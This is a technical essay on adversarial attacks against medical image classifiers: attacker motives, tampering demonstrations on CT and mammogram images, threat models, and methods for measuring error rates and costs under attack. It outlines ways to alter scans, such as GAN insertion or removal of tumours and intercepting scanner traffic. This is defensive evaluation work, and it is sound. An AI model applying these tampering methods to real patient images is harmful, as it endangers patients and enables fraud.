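
Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the best-known version of the argument from incentives in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, which expands on the 2018 preprint. They start with medical billing in the United States, where doctors earn more when insurers approve more procedures and insurers save money when they refuse. They cite an estimate that medical fraud is already a $250 billion industry. Insurers use machine learning to check claims, and many have begun to ask for images or other data as proof. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect some of the people who now manipulate billing codes to start manipulating images.

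False billing generally requires a normal-to-disease attack. An insurer might pay to remove a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant, so a dishonest dermatologist would want harmless moles to test positive. The 2018 preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. A patient might also want a false positive to support his own insurance claim. In one of Mirsky and colleagues' scenarios, the patient fakes an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to his scan.

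Someone who wants a patient to go untreated would choose a disease-to-normal attack, and so would a person hiding his own illness, perhaps to get life insurance. An attacker who wants to disrupt a screening service would probably do the reverse and cause many false positives. The classifier in the screening example already raises 990 false alarms per 10,000 patients, so ten more would go unnoticed, but another 1,000 would roughly double the number of healthy people the clinic has to recall.

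An attacker's motive only loosely predicts whether they will want a missed detection or a false positive, though. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The insurer could save money by perturbing mildly positive images so that the classifier labels them normal. A drug company could make tumours appear to have shrunk after treatment. An attacker who means harm may prefer a false positive. Mirsky and colleagues describe one who adds cancer to a politician's scan so that the politician withdraws from an election. The scare may be enough to cause the withdrawal even if further tests rule out cancer before any treatment.

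### Why not alter the report instead?

Anyone who can change an image in a hospital's system can probably change a written report, which is easier. The archive that Mirsky and colleagues describe holds both, and rewriting "suspicious mass" as "no abnormality" takes no knowledge of neural networks. A small perturbation hides the evidence no better than a false report does, because in both cases the image still shows the disease and the next doctor who opens it may correct the mistake. An attacker can remove that risk only by replacing the diseased tissue in the image.

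This objection is convincing for an intruder who breaks into a hospital, but much weaker when one party supplies the image and another runs the classifier. The dishonest dermatologist can't edit the insurer's result, but he takes the photograph. Finlayson and colleagues expect him to start by submitting pictures of other patients' moles, and to turn to perturbations only when insurers begin checking whose mole it is. Such checks are possible because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A small perturbation leaves the identifying features in place. He could also perturb only borderline images, on which specialists disagree, so an auditor would struggle to show that the result was wrong.

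The objection gives a hospital reason to assume a lower attack rate, particularly for attacks by outsiders, but it has no bearing on how the classifier performs once an attack happens. Finlayson and colleagues were unsure how soon to act, because rules written early might commit hospitals to defending against the wrong attacker.

### Incidents and demonstrations

In the same 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where two of them worked, also said that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

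Warnings published in 2026 still describe hypothetical attacks. In *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the researcher Mickael Tordjman describes the danger if hackers were to insert false images into a hospital's network. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska justify their work on detecting attacks by citing laboratory results and data breaches that exposed nearly 50 million American patient records in 2022. Those breaches show that intruders can reach medical data, but not that they have altered images to deceive a classifier. Neither source cites a confirmed case of such an attack.

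The demonstration by Mirsky and colleagues came closest to a real incident. With a hospital's permission, they covertly installed a device between a CT scanner and the archive and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. Much of the traffic was unencrypted. The test showed that an intruder could access scans in that hospital, but not that any criminal had done so.

Testers have no documented series of attacks from which to estimate an attack rate, so they have to assume a rate. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a hospital that never checks its images for tampering would probably record a successful attack as an ordinary misdiagnosis.

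### Would a radiologist notice?

If a perturbation is too small to see, the tumour is still visible, so a radiologist who looks at the image can disagree with the classifier and protect the patient without noticing the tampering. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch this kind of attack for that reason. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite an attack that radiologists failed to detect, but radiologists who miss a perturbation may still diagnose the patient correctly.

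An attack that changes the anatomy in an image can also mislead the radiologist. Mirsky and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other cannot distinguish from real ones, to add lung nodules to CT scans or replace real nodules with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were altered. Counting each radiologist's reading of each patient separately, they reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the program had added it, and found no cancer in 81 of 90 where it had removed it. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans. The article's text gives the success rate for removal as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, but its patient-by-patient results come to 90%.

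Warning the radiologists helped them recognise added cancers more than removed ones. In a second trial of 20 scans, they knew about the attack and had to look for it. Added cancers still fooled them 60% or 70% of the time and removed cancers 87% or 90%, as the article gives different figures in different passages. Between them they recognised only 2 of 30 removals. Each kind of altered scan appeared only five times, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is plausible because an added nodule gives a suspicious radiologist something to inspect.

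The quality of the forgery also matters. When Mirsky and colleagues pasted in nodules cut from other scans instead of using the GAN, one of the radiologists spotted all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

### The 2021 mammogram study

Zhou and colleagues tested a classifier and radiologists on altered mammograms. They collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had breast cancer, and trained the classifier to distinguish images with cancer from normal ones. They also trained two GAN-based programs, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and the other to remove it from images with cancer.

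Before any alteration, the classifier correctly identified 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 normal ones. Removing the cancer changed its result to normal for 42 of those 44 images (95.5%), and inserting cancer changed its result to positive for 209 of the 319 normal images (65.5%). The headline figure of 69.1% combines the two and mostly reflects the normal images, because there were about seven times as many. At the threshold used, the classifier already missed 40% of cancers and raised false alarms on only 12% of normal images. This bias towards normal results may explain part of the difference between the two rates.

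These results measure something slightly different from what a test with small perturbations measures. If the attacker has removed the tumour from the image, a classifier that reports "normal" has classified the image correctly, even though the patient has a tumour. More training wouldn't fix this, because the tumour is no longer in the image. The hospital would have to detect that the image had been altered.

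Five breast radiologists then looked at a mixture of genuine and altered images and labelled each one real, fake or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 genuine images, each beside its altered version, and repeated the test on new images.

| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Altered images recognised | Of those with cancer inserted | Of those with cancer removed | Altered images recognised after training | Genuine images accepted, before → after training |
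|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 53% | 39% | 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 35% | 34% | 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 71% | 68% | 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 43% | 50% | 27% | 61% → 65% |

Experience did not predict who would do well. After training, radiologists 2 and 3 recognised more of the altered images, while radiologist 5 recognised fewer. The figures for removed cancers come from only 38 images in the first test, so they are less certain than those for inserted ones. The radiologists didn't diagnose anyone, so the study can't show how many patients they would have treated wrongly.

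Zhou and colleagues suggest that suspecting some genuine images may be acceptable. That depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms have been altered. Radiologist 4, the best of the five, would catch about 7 of them after training but would also call about 500 genuine images fake. A hospital could not investigate 500 images for every 7 real attacks without a quicker way to check them.

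A newer study, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, tested whether radiologists could recognise entirely artificial X-rays. The Straits Times reports that 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes without a warning. Once they knew that some images were artificial, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake* adds that the best radiologist recognised 92% of the fakes and the worst 58%, and that years of experience again made no difference. The study is relevant to attacks that replace the whole image. Such attacks would be harder in a hospital, where radiologists can compare a new image with the patient's earlier scans and notes, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

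### When nobody looks at a normal result

A radiologist can correct the classifier only if they see the image in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved the first image classifier that can make a diagnosis without a clinician, a program for diabetic eye disease. When a classifier works alone, a disease-to-normal attack may go unnoticed until the patient's next examination or first symptoms. A normal-to-disease attack usually leads to a referral, which frightens the patient and takes up an appointment, but the specialist can then find that nothing is wrong.

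Some hospitals may instead have radiologists read every image and use a classifier only to set the order. A disease-to-normal attack then delays the diagnosis. The harm depends on the disease and the length of the delay. A few hours could be disastrous for a bleed in the brain but would matter little for most breast cancers.

An attacker gains less from fooling a classifier that serves as a second reader. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 85 of 100 cancers and the classifier points out 7 more. If an invisible perturbation fools the classifier on every image, those 7 will be missed, but the radiologist will still find the other 85 if he reads as carefully as he would alone. If he relies on the classifier's "normal" results, he may miss some of the 85 as well. A tester can measure these additional misses only by giving radiologists the attacked images together with the classifier's wrong results.

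Clinician review offers no protection when the clinician is the attacker. For example, a dermatologist who perturbs photographs to justify surgery also decides whether to operate.

### A threat model for the screening example

Suppose the classifier in the screening example works alone, so a radiologist sees only the 1,080 patients it flags. For simplicity, assume each patient has one image. The hospital might test against the following two attackers.

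| | Disease-to-normal attack | Normal-to-disease attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a particular patient's cancer from being found | Earn fees from unneeded follow-up tests |
| Attacker | An intruder who can alter images in the archive | A clinic that takes the mammograms and does the follow-up |
| Knowledge of the classifier | Has a copy, including the weights | Has no copy and trains a surrogate |
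| Perturbation budget | 2/255 of the brightness range for any pixel of the full-size image | The same, plus rotations of up to 5 degrees |
| Images reached | 1 of the 100 with cancer | 500 of the 9,900 without |
| Who sees the result | Probably nobody until the next screening round | A radiologist at the clinic, who may share the motive |

The tester should attack all 100 cancer images, even though this intruder reaches only one, because nobody knows in advance which patient he will choose. The hospital will need the number of images he reaches later, when it estimates the total harm. In this example, the attack rates are 1% for diseased images and about 5% for normal ones.

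The two attackers also differ in what they know and in how they may change an image. If the classifier does worse against the intruder, the reason may be that he has a copy of the weights, rather than that the classifier is especially weak on diseased images. To compare the two error rates fairly, the tester should also run the same white-box attack, with the same perturbation budget and no rotations, both to make diseased images pass as healthy and to make healthy images pass as diseased.

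## Measuring each error rate under attack

Once the attackers are described, a tester can measure how often each error occurs when every test image comes under attack. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set the operating threshold on unattacked images from outside the test set, and leave it fixed.
2. Run the classifier on the unattacked test images and record both error rates. These are the clean rates.
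3. Attack each diseased image, trying to push its score below the threshold.
4. Attack each normal image, trying to push its score up to the threshold or above.
5. Count the errors in each class and divide by the number of images in that class.
6. Repeat the attacks and the counts at several perturbation budgets.

### The two rates as worst cases

The missed-detection rate under attack is the share of diseased images that the classifier would call normal after some change within the budget. One such change is enough, even if almost every other change of the same size would leave the result alone. Write s for the score, t for the operating threshold, δ for the change and ε for the budget. Then:

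missed-detection rate under attack = share of diseased images x for which s(x + δ) < t for some δ no larger than ε

false-positive rate under attack = share of normal images x for which s(x + δ) ≥ t for some δ no larger than ε

The attacker may also leave an image unchanged. An image that the classifier already gets wrong therefore counts as an error under attack, so neither rate can be lower than its clean rate.

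Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define a single error rate of this kind for both classes together. They split it into two parts: the ordinary error rate, and the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to carry them across. The same split works within each class. A diseased image ends up missed either because the classifier missed it from the start or because the classifier detected it and the attack then hid it. So:

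missed-detection rate under attack = clean rate + (1 − clean rate) × attack success rate on detected diseased images

false-positive rate under attack = clean rate + (1 − clean rate) × attack success rate on correctly read normal images

A tester needs both rates because a classifier can have a perfect score on one and still be useless. One that reports disease for every image never misses a case, even under attack, but its false-positive rate is 100%. Zhang and colleagues include such a classifier in an invented example where half the cases are positive and every case is close enough to the opposite class for an attacker to move it there. The best possible classifier makes no errors without an attack but gets every case wrong under attack. The one that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time in both conditions, so it has the lower error rate under attack.

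### Two models with the same robust accuracy

Suppose two classifiers, Model A and Model B, both have clean error rates of 10%. A tester attacks 100 diseased and 100 normal images with the same method and budget.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean missed-detection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Clean false-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Attack success on detected diseased images | 60% | 10% |
| Attack success on correctly read normal images | 10% | 60% |
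| Missed-detection rate under attack | 64% | 19% |
| False-positive rate under attack | 19% | 64% |
| Robust accuracy | 58.5% | 58.5% |

Model A misses 10 of the 100 diseased images before the attack and another 54 under attack, for a total of 64. It raises false alarms on 10 of the 100 normal images before the attack and another 9 under attack, for a total of 19. That is 83 errors in 200 images, or a robust accuracy of 58.5%. Model B has the same robust accuracy with the counts reversed, at 19 missed detections and 64 false alarms. The two models would do very different amounts of harm wherever a missed disease is worse than a false alarm.

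At 1% prevalence, robust accuracy would be about 81% for Model A and about 36% for Model B, even though Model A misses 64% of the cancers under attack.

Gaps this wide do occur, at least in car network security. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) attacked classifiers that look for malicious messages on a car's internal network, and counted false alarms and missed messages separately. In one scenario, a classifier built from many decision trees missed 99.7% of the malicious messages under projected gradient descent but flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones.

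### Repeating the test over several budgets

Testing at one attack budget measures the error rates only at that budget, and the attacker may choose another. Of two classifiers, the one with fewer missed detections at 2/255 may have more at 8/255. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that comparisons of defences tend to use a single budget, often the one used to train the defence, and recommends a wide range instead. For a medical classifier, the tester should plot missed detections and false positives as separate curves over that range.

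The tester doesn't always need a separate attack for every point on the curve. Some attacks search for the smallest change that flips an image's result. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, point out that a tester can sort the images by the size of that change and read off the whole curve. The missed-detection rate at a given budget is then the share of diseased images whose smallest change is no larger than the budget, counting the change as zero for images the classifier already missed.

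Very large budgets are clinically meaningless but useful for checking the attack. A change of half the brightness range can turn any image into the same flat grey, and Carlini and colleagues use this to show that no classifier can beat random guessing at that budget. With two classes, the missed-detection rate must be 100% if the classifier calls the grey image normal, and the false-positive rate must be 100% if it calls the image diseased. If neither measured rate has reached 100% by that budget, the attack is faulty.

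A large change may also erase the disease from the image, particularly in attacks that don't limit how much the pixels can change. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to rebuild each X-ray and adjusted the generator's text input until the classifier made an error. A clinician read 95.9% of the altered images the same way as the originals in the single-disease test, but only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. For the other 26.2%, the classifier may have been responding to a real change in what the X-ray showed. A tester who uses such an attack should count only the altered images that clinicians confirm still show the original diagnosis.

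### Attacks that use the wrong threshold

Pal and colleagues count an attack on their single-disease classifier as successful when the score crosses 0.5. Much attack software also uses this threshold, but a clinic may use another. If a clinic reports disease at 0.2 or above, an attack that lowers a diseased image's score from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as a success, though the clinic's system would still flag the patient. An attack that raises a normal image's score from 0.05 to 0.35 counts as a failure, though it would cause a false positive at the clinic. Testing at 0.5 therefore overstates missed detections and understates false positives for this clinic.

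The attack has to target the clinic's threshold of 0.2, because rescoring the finished images at 0.2 can still count too few missed detections. If the attack stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, a few more steps might have taken it below 0.2. When the model computes its score by applying the logistic function to a sum z, the tester can subtract ln(t / (1 − t)) from z before running the attack, where t is the clinic's threshold. For a threshold of 0.2, this means adding 1.39 to z, so that a shifted score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.2.

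A tester can also go wrong by choosing the threshold after seeing the attacked scores. Suppose an attack pushes every diseased image to a score between 0.15 and 0.19, while unattacked normal images stay below 0.1. A new threshold of 0.12 would separate the two groups perfectly and make the attack look harmless, but the clinic, still using a threshold of 0.2, would miss every case. The clinic can lower its threshold as a precaution, but only before the test, and the results should include the false positives that the lower threshold causes on unattacked images.

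The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a chosen threshold, but it also does not distinguish missed detections from false positives. Suppose one attack lowers z by 2 for every diseased image, and another raises z by 2 for every normal image. Both attacks lower the z of every diseased image by 2 relative to every normal image, so they produce the same AUC. At a fixed threshold, however, the first attack can cause only missed detections and the second only false positives. When a tester attacks both classes, the AUC combines the two effects. The score distributions in *AdAUC* (2022), a paper on training classifiers to keep a high AUC under attack, show one attack both raising the scores of negative examples and lowering those of positive examples.

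Pal and colleagues report their main results as AUC. For one network that detects a partly collapsed lung, AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39, which means that an attacked normal image outscored an attacked diseased one about 61% of the time. AUC alone doesn't give either error rate. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) also reports the share of positives detected at a 5% false-positive rate. That figure is closer to what a clinic needs, as long as the threshold for the 5% rate is set using unattacked images.

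### Pooled success rates and differing denominators

A pooled attack success rate, which covers both classes, depends on the proportion of each class in the test set. For Models A and B, the pooled rate is 35% on a balanced set. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used a chest X-ray test set with 390 pneumonia images and 234 normal ones, and a retinal test set with 506 diseased images and 134 healthy ones. With the chest X-ray mix, the same models would have pooled rates of 41% for Model A and 29% for Model B. With the retinal mix, the rates would be about 50% and 20%.

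Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix of diseased and healthy images but still combines the two error rates. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to resist attacks kept a balanced accuracy of 73.85% on chest X-rays for pneumonia when AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Its error rates under attack must add up to about 52 percentage points, but they could be 26% each, or 2% and 50%. Both rates can be determined only for the classifiers without that training, whose balanced accuracy fell to 0%, so each rate must be 100%.

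Published success rates also use different denominators. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the original image to be correctly classified, while others do not. For Model A, the disease-to-normal success rate is 60% of the detected diseased images, or 64% of all diseased images. The formula above needs the 60% figure. Using 64% would count the clean errors twice and give a missed-detection rate of 67.6%.

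The difference can be extreme when the classifier was poor before the attack. Hossain and Moriano divide by all attacked messages, and in one scenario they report a 100% success rate for attacks that hide malicious messages from a neural network. That figure comes from six messages, and the network had already missed all 88 malicious messages in the unattacked data, so the attack could not have made detection worse.

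In another of their scenarios, a decision tree missed 570 malicious messages before the fast gradient sign attack and 13 after it. A worst-case attack cannot reduce the number of misses, because the attacker could have left every message unchanged. Either the attack made some missed messages detectable, or some missed messages dropped out of the attacked set. A tester can prevent both problems by attacking every image in the class and keeping the unaltered image among the candidates, so that an error on the unaltered image still counts.

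### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

A low error rate under attack may mean only that the attack was poor. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the loss, and some classifiers give misleading gradients without being any safer. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies two superficial causes of failed attacks besides the rounding of gradients in very confident classifiers. Some operations inside the network can make the gradient erratic, and training can produce a network on which the attack needs more steps than usual.

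In a medical classifier, the rounding fault may affect only one class. Suppose the classifier gives most diseased images a score of 0.99999999 and most normal images a score near 0.2. Rounding could then reduce the gradient to zero for the diseased images but not for the normal ones. The measured missed-detection rate would be too low, and the tester would conclude that false positives were the main danger. Attacking the sum z, before the classifier converts it to a score, avoids this particular fault.

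Carlini and colleagues list checks that often expose a weak attack, and a tester should run them on diseased and normal images separately. The error rate should rise with the budget. An attack with many small steps should cause more errors than one with a single step, and a white-box attack should cause more than a black-box one. Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. Random changes within the budget should not uncover errors that the attack missed.

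*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies such checks to a defended image classifier. Accuracy was 76.81% after one step of projected gradient descent and 44.83% after 40 steps. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy under the 40-step attack fell to 8.12%. Perturbations transferred from another network did less damage, leaving accuracy at 70.13%. For images still classified correctly after the attack, 100,000 random changes produced no further errors. The 40-step attack passed every check but had not found the worst case, since AutoAttack lowered accuracy at the smallest budget to 39.43%. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

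They also advise against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone, or on several attacks that are nearly the same. The basic iterative method differs from projected gradient descent only in its starting point. Hossain and Moriano use these two attacks and the fast gradient sign method, so their tests cover less variety than three distinct attacks would. For a budget of 8/255 on ordinary photographs, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some cases needed a million. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers six measurements, taken while an attack runs, that automatically detect known faults.

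### Why the measured rates are lower bounds

Each successful attack proves that the classifier can make that error within the budget. When an attack fails, another method might still have worked, so the measured rates are lower bounds on the worst-case rates defined above. For most networks, the exact worst-case rates would take too long to calculate, but for some classifiers a mathematical proof can provide an upper bound.

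The tester can raise the lower bound by running different attacks and counting an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein observe that two attacks may leave a classifier with similar accuracy but succeed on different images. Suppose one attack hides 45 of Model A's 90 detected diseased images, and a second also hides 45, 36 of them the same. Together they hide 54, which gives the 64% missed-detection rate in the table. Either attack alone would have given 55%.

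Comparisons between the two rates need the same caution, because a low rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a resistant classifier. Model A's false-positive rate of 19% is lower than its missed-detection rate of 64%, but a better normal-to-disease attack might close the gap.

### A 2026 study of metrics beyond attack success rate

In April 2026, Curl and colleagues published a large study of what attack success rates leave out. They used four sets of medical images: tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays. They ran seven attacks at five perturbation budgets on seven networks. Four were convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, and three were vision transformers, which compare all parts of the image with one another. The team computed each perturbation on one network and tested it on every network of the same family, which gave 3,500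 combinations. For each combination, they recorded the success rate, the remaining accuracy and three measures of how much the image had changed. These were the ℓ2 distance; the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the size of the change with the brightness range; and the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in the original and altered images.

The three measures of change agreed closely with one another, but the success rate was almost unrelated to any of them. Its correlation with each measure was at most 0.17 in absolute value for both families of networks. Increasing the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, barely affected the success rate. It stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for perturbations transferred between convolutional networks, and between 99.5% and 100% for white-box attacks on the transformers.

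Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate is inadequate on its own and that a test should also report how visible the changes are. This is sensible, since an attack that works at 2/255 is a greater threat than one that needs 32/255. Their evidence that budget and success are generally unconnected is weaker. A success rate that stays flat as the budget grows is one of the warning signs on Carlini and colleagues' list. A rate of 99.5% has almost no room to rise, but that can't explain a curve that is flat at 77%.

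A likelier explanation is that the networks often misclassified the images even before the attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and did no further training on medical images. They also counted every image that a network misclassified after the attack as a success, including any that it would have got wrong anyway. A network that guessed at random among the nine tissue types in their slides would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack. If the networks were close to guessing, much of the reported success came from errors they would have made anyway, and a larger budget could add little. This would also fit the finding that six attacks of very different strength all had transfer success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%.

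The study does not separate missed detections from false positives. Its image sets have between 5 and 14 classes, its attacks are designed to cause any wrong answer, and its success rates combine errors across all classes. Classifying a melanoma as a harmless mole therefore counts the same as the reverse error.

### Several images per patient

Most attack tests count errors per image, but hospitals make decisions about patients. Suppose Model A reads four mammogram images per patient and flags the patient if any one looks suspicious. Before the attack, it reads all four correctly. Suppose the attack succeeds on 60% of images that show cancer and 10% of healthy images, and that success on one image is independent of success on another. To hide a cancer that shows in two images, the attacker must succeed on both, which happens for 60% × 60%, or 36%, of such patients. To cause a false alarm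 in a healthy patient, he needs to succeed on only one of the four images, and his chance of doing so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

The model is six times as easy to push towards a missed detection as towards a false positive when the tester counts images, but about equally easy to push either way when the tester counts patients. If the attack instead always succeeded or failed on all of a patient's images together, the patient figures would match the image figures of 60% and 10%. Only a test that attacks whole examinations can show the actual patient figures. That test should combine images by the hospital's own rule and aim the attack at the combined result.

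### How many images the test needs

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain rate if the test set is small. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed rate p in n images, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and is unrelated to the classifier's sum. If Model A misses 64 of 100 diseased images under attack, the interval for its miss rate is about 54% to 73%. If it raises false alarms on 19 of 100 normal images, the interval for its false positive rate is about 13% to 28%. With 1,000 diseased images and the same miss rate, the first interval would narrow to between 61% and 67%. The Wilson interval also works when there are no errors. If a classifier misses none of 30 attacked diseased images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%.

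The precision of each error rate depends on the number of images in its class, diseased or healthy. Attacks take a lot of computing time, so researchers often run them on only part of a test set. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used 1,024 images for AutoAttack. A random sample of that size from a screening programme with a prevalence of 1% would contain about ten cancers, far too few to measure a missed-detection rate. Testers calculate each rate within its own class, so they can add as many diseased images as they can find without biasing either rate, provided the images are typical of the disease the hospital sees.

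The formula assumes that the images are independent, but four mammograms of one woman are not. Treating them as four separate results makes the interval too narrow. The tester can either count one result per patient or repeatedly draw random samples of patients, keeping each patient's images together, and see how much the rate varies.

None of these intervals accounts for the attack being weak. Model A's interval covers only the missed-detection rates that the same attack would probably produce on other images of the same kind, so a stronger attack could push the rate above the interval's upper limit of 73%.

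## Combining the two rates into a cost under attack

To turn the two error rates under attack into a cost, a tester also needs the attack rate, the share of images in clinical use that someone has altered. It takes separate values for diseased and normal images, because a person who wants to hide a cancer has no reason to alter healthy patients' scans. With one image per patient, the formula is:

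expected cost = diseased patients × cost ratio × [clean missed-detection rate + attack rate on diseased images × rise under attack] + normal patients × [clean false-positive rate + attack rate on normal images × rise under attack]

The rise under attack is the error rate under attack minus the clean rate. The unit of cost is still one false alarm. If both attack rates are 0, the formula gives the ordinary expected cost. If both are 1, the error rates under attack replace the clean rates.

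### Models A and B at 20 to 1

Models A and B both have clean error rates of 10%. Under attack, Model A misses 64% of diseased images and flags 19% of normal ones, while Model B misses 19% and flags 64%. If each model screens 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 1% and an attacker alters every image, Model A misses 64 cancers and raises 1,881 false alarms. With a missed cancer weighted 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, its total cost is 64 × 20 + 1,881 = 3,161. Model B misses 19 cancers and raises 6,336 false alarms, for a total cost of 19 × 20 + 6,336 = 6,716.

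| Prevalence | Images attacked | Cost of Model A | Cost of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| 1% | All | 3,161 | 6,716 |
| 1% | Diseased only | 2,270 | 1,370 |
| 1% | Normal only | 2,081 | 6,536 |
| 20% | None | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 20% | All | 27,120 | 12,720 |

Model A misses more than three times as many cancers as Model B, and each missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms. Model A's cost is still less than half of Model B's when the attacker alters every image at 1% prevalence, because Model B raises more false alarms and there are 99 healthy patients for every patient with cancer. A high cost ratio is therefore not enough to determine which model is safer. Model B has the lower cost if the attacker alters only diseased images, or if prevalence is 20%.

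When every image is attacked, Model A misses 45 more cancers than Model B, and Model B raises 4,455 more false alarms. The models' costs are equal if one missed cancer is as bad as 4,455/45 = 99 false alarms. This break-even ratio equals the odds against disease at 1% prevalence because the models differ by 45 percentage points on both error rates. At 20% prevalence, the ratio is 4 to 1. If the gaps are unequal, the break-even ratio is the odds against disease times the gap in false-positive rates, divided by the gap in missed-detection rates. For example, if Model B had flagged 40% of normal images under attack instead of 64%, the ratio at 1% prevalence would be about 46 to 1.

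Mammography ratios fall on both sides of 99. When every image is attacked, Model A is the better choice at the Dutch figure of 18 to 35, and Model B is better at the American estimate of 162.

The tester should also compare both models with using no classifier. At 1% prevalence, recalling nobody costs 2,000, so both models do worse under a full attack than no screening. At 20% prevalence, recalling everybody costs 8,000, which is also less than either model costs under a full attack.

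### Assumptions behind the formula

In the threat model for the screening example, an intruder reaches 1 of the 100 cancer images and a clinic reaches 500 of the 9,900 normal ones. If the error rates above hold for both attackers, the cost is 1,246 for Model A and 1,462 for Model B. The clinic adds 45 false alarms to Model A's total and 270 to Model B's.

These figures assume that the attacked images are typical of their class. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can cause more errors by trying the attack on every image and altering only those where it works. Model A has 891 normal images on which the attack would cause a new false alarm. If the clinic could reach all 9,900 normal images and chose its 500 from those 891, it would cause 500 false alarms instead of 45. It could do the same to Model B, and both models would then have a cost of about 1,700. The number of errors such an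 attacker adds is the smaller of the number of images he alters and the number on which the attack works.

The formula also assumes that the attacker knows who is ill. An attacker who doesn't know might try to lower the score of every patient the classifier flags. If he does this to Model A's 1,080 flagged patients and succeeds with 60% of them, he hides 54 cancers, which adds 1,080 to the cost, but he also removes 594 false alarms, which subtracts 594. The net increase is only 486.

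Sampling error in the false-positive rate can affect the cost more than sampling error in the missed-detection rate. With 100 test images in each class, the 95% interval for Model A's missed-detection rate under attack corresponds to a missed-cancer cost of about 1,090 to 1,450. The interval for its false-positive rate corresponds to a false-alarm cost of about 1,240 to 2,750, a range about four times as wide. At low prevalence, a tester who wants a more precise total should add normal images first, even though missed cancers are the more serious error.

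### Cost-sensitive robust error and robust cost

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) proposed two measures that include costs when testing classifiers under attack. Each entry in their cost matrix gives the harm done if an attacker can get an image of one class classified as another. An entry of 0 means nobody would gain from that misclassification. They count an image as vulnerable unless a mathematical proof rules out every harmful misclassification within the perturbation budget.

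When the matrix contains only zeros and ones, the cost-sensitive robust error is the number of images that the proof fails to protect, divided by the number of images in classes where some error matters. When the entries are real costs, the robust cost is the total cost of all errors that the proof fails to rule out, divided by the same number of images.

Suppose a proof guarantees that Model A correctly classifies 30 of 100 diseased test images and 75 of 100 normal ones under attack. If the cost matrix counts only missed detections, the cost-sensitive robust error is 70%, which is an upper limit on the missed-detection rate under attack. If a missed detection costs 20 and a false positive costs 1, the robust cost is (70 × 20 + 25 × 1) / 200, or about 7.1 per image.

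That average is for a test set in which half the images show disease. For 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, the same counts give 100 × 20 × 0.70 + 9,900 × 0.25 = 3,875. The attacks on Model A gave 3,161, so, sampling error aside, the true worst case is between 3,161 and 3,875.

With more than two classes, robust cost can exceed the greatest harm an attacker could do. If an attacker could make the classifier assign an image to either of two wrong classes, with costs of 10 and 5, the formula adds them to get 15, although the classifier can give only one answer.

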